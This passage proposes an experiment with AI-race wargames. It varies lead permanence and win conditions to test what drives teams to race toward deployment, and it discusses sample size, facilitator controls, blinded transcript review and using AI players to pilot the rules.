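| Version | If the real incentive drives racing | If the scoring drives racing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lead, win condition | 1 | 1 |
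| Permanent lead, no win condition | 1 | 6 |
| Temporary lead, win condition | 6 | 1 |
| Temporary lead, no win condition | 6 | 6 |

Real results would probably be messier. If teams often waited only when the lead was temporary and there was no win condition, then either a lasting lead or a win condition would be enough to make them race. If they rarely waited in any version, something else would be making them race, perhaps their expectations or another rule.

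Forty games of four hours would take 160 hours, less than the almost 200 hours that the Intelligence Rising study covers. Each comparison would have 20 games on each side, enough to reliably detect a rise in waiting from 10% of games to about 50%, but not to 25%.

The other conditions would have to stay the same. Facilitators would use written odds for theft, cheating and unsafe AI, and would not reveal which turn was the last. They would come from several organisations, and each would run all four versions. People who didn't know which version a team had played would read its transcript and decide whether it had really waited. Each version would also need the same mix of players, including people with no connection to the AI safety community.

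Reddie and colleagues argue that a wargame can't be fully realistic, engaging and easy to analyse all at once. Under such tight control, players with no score and little freedom may stop caring, and if a bored team waits, its boredom would look like caution. Organisers should therefore ask teams to explain their decision and let them invent their own moves up to the point of deployment.

Before recruiting 400 people, organisers could have AI models play hundreds of games in hours to find rules that are confusing or have unexpectedly large effects. They would still need games with human players for evidence about human behaviour.

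The same experiment could test the third explanation with little extra work. After the decision to deploy, each player would privately write down what information, power or plan their team had lacked. If groups in all four versions listed the same things, neither the stakes nor the scoring would explain the overlap. A government could then check whether it has what the teams lacked.
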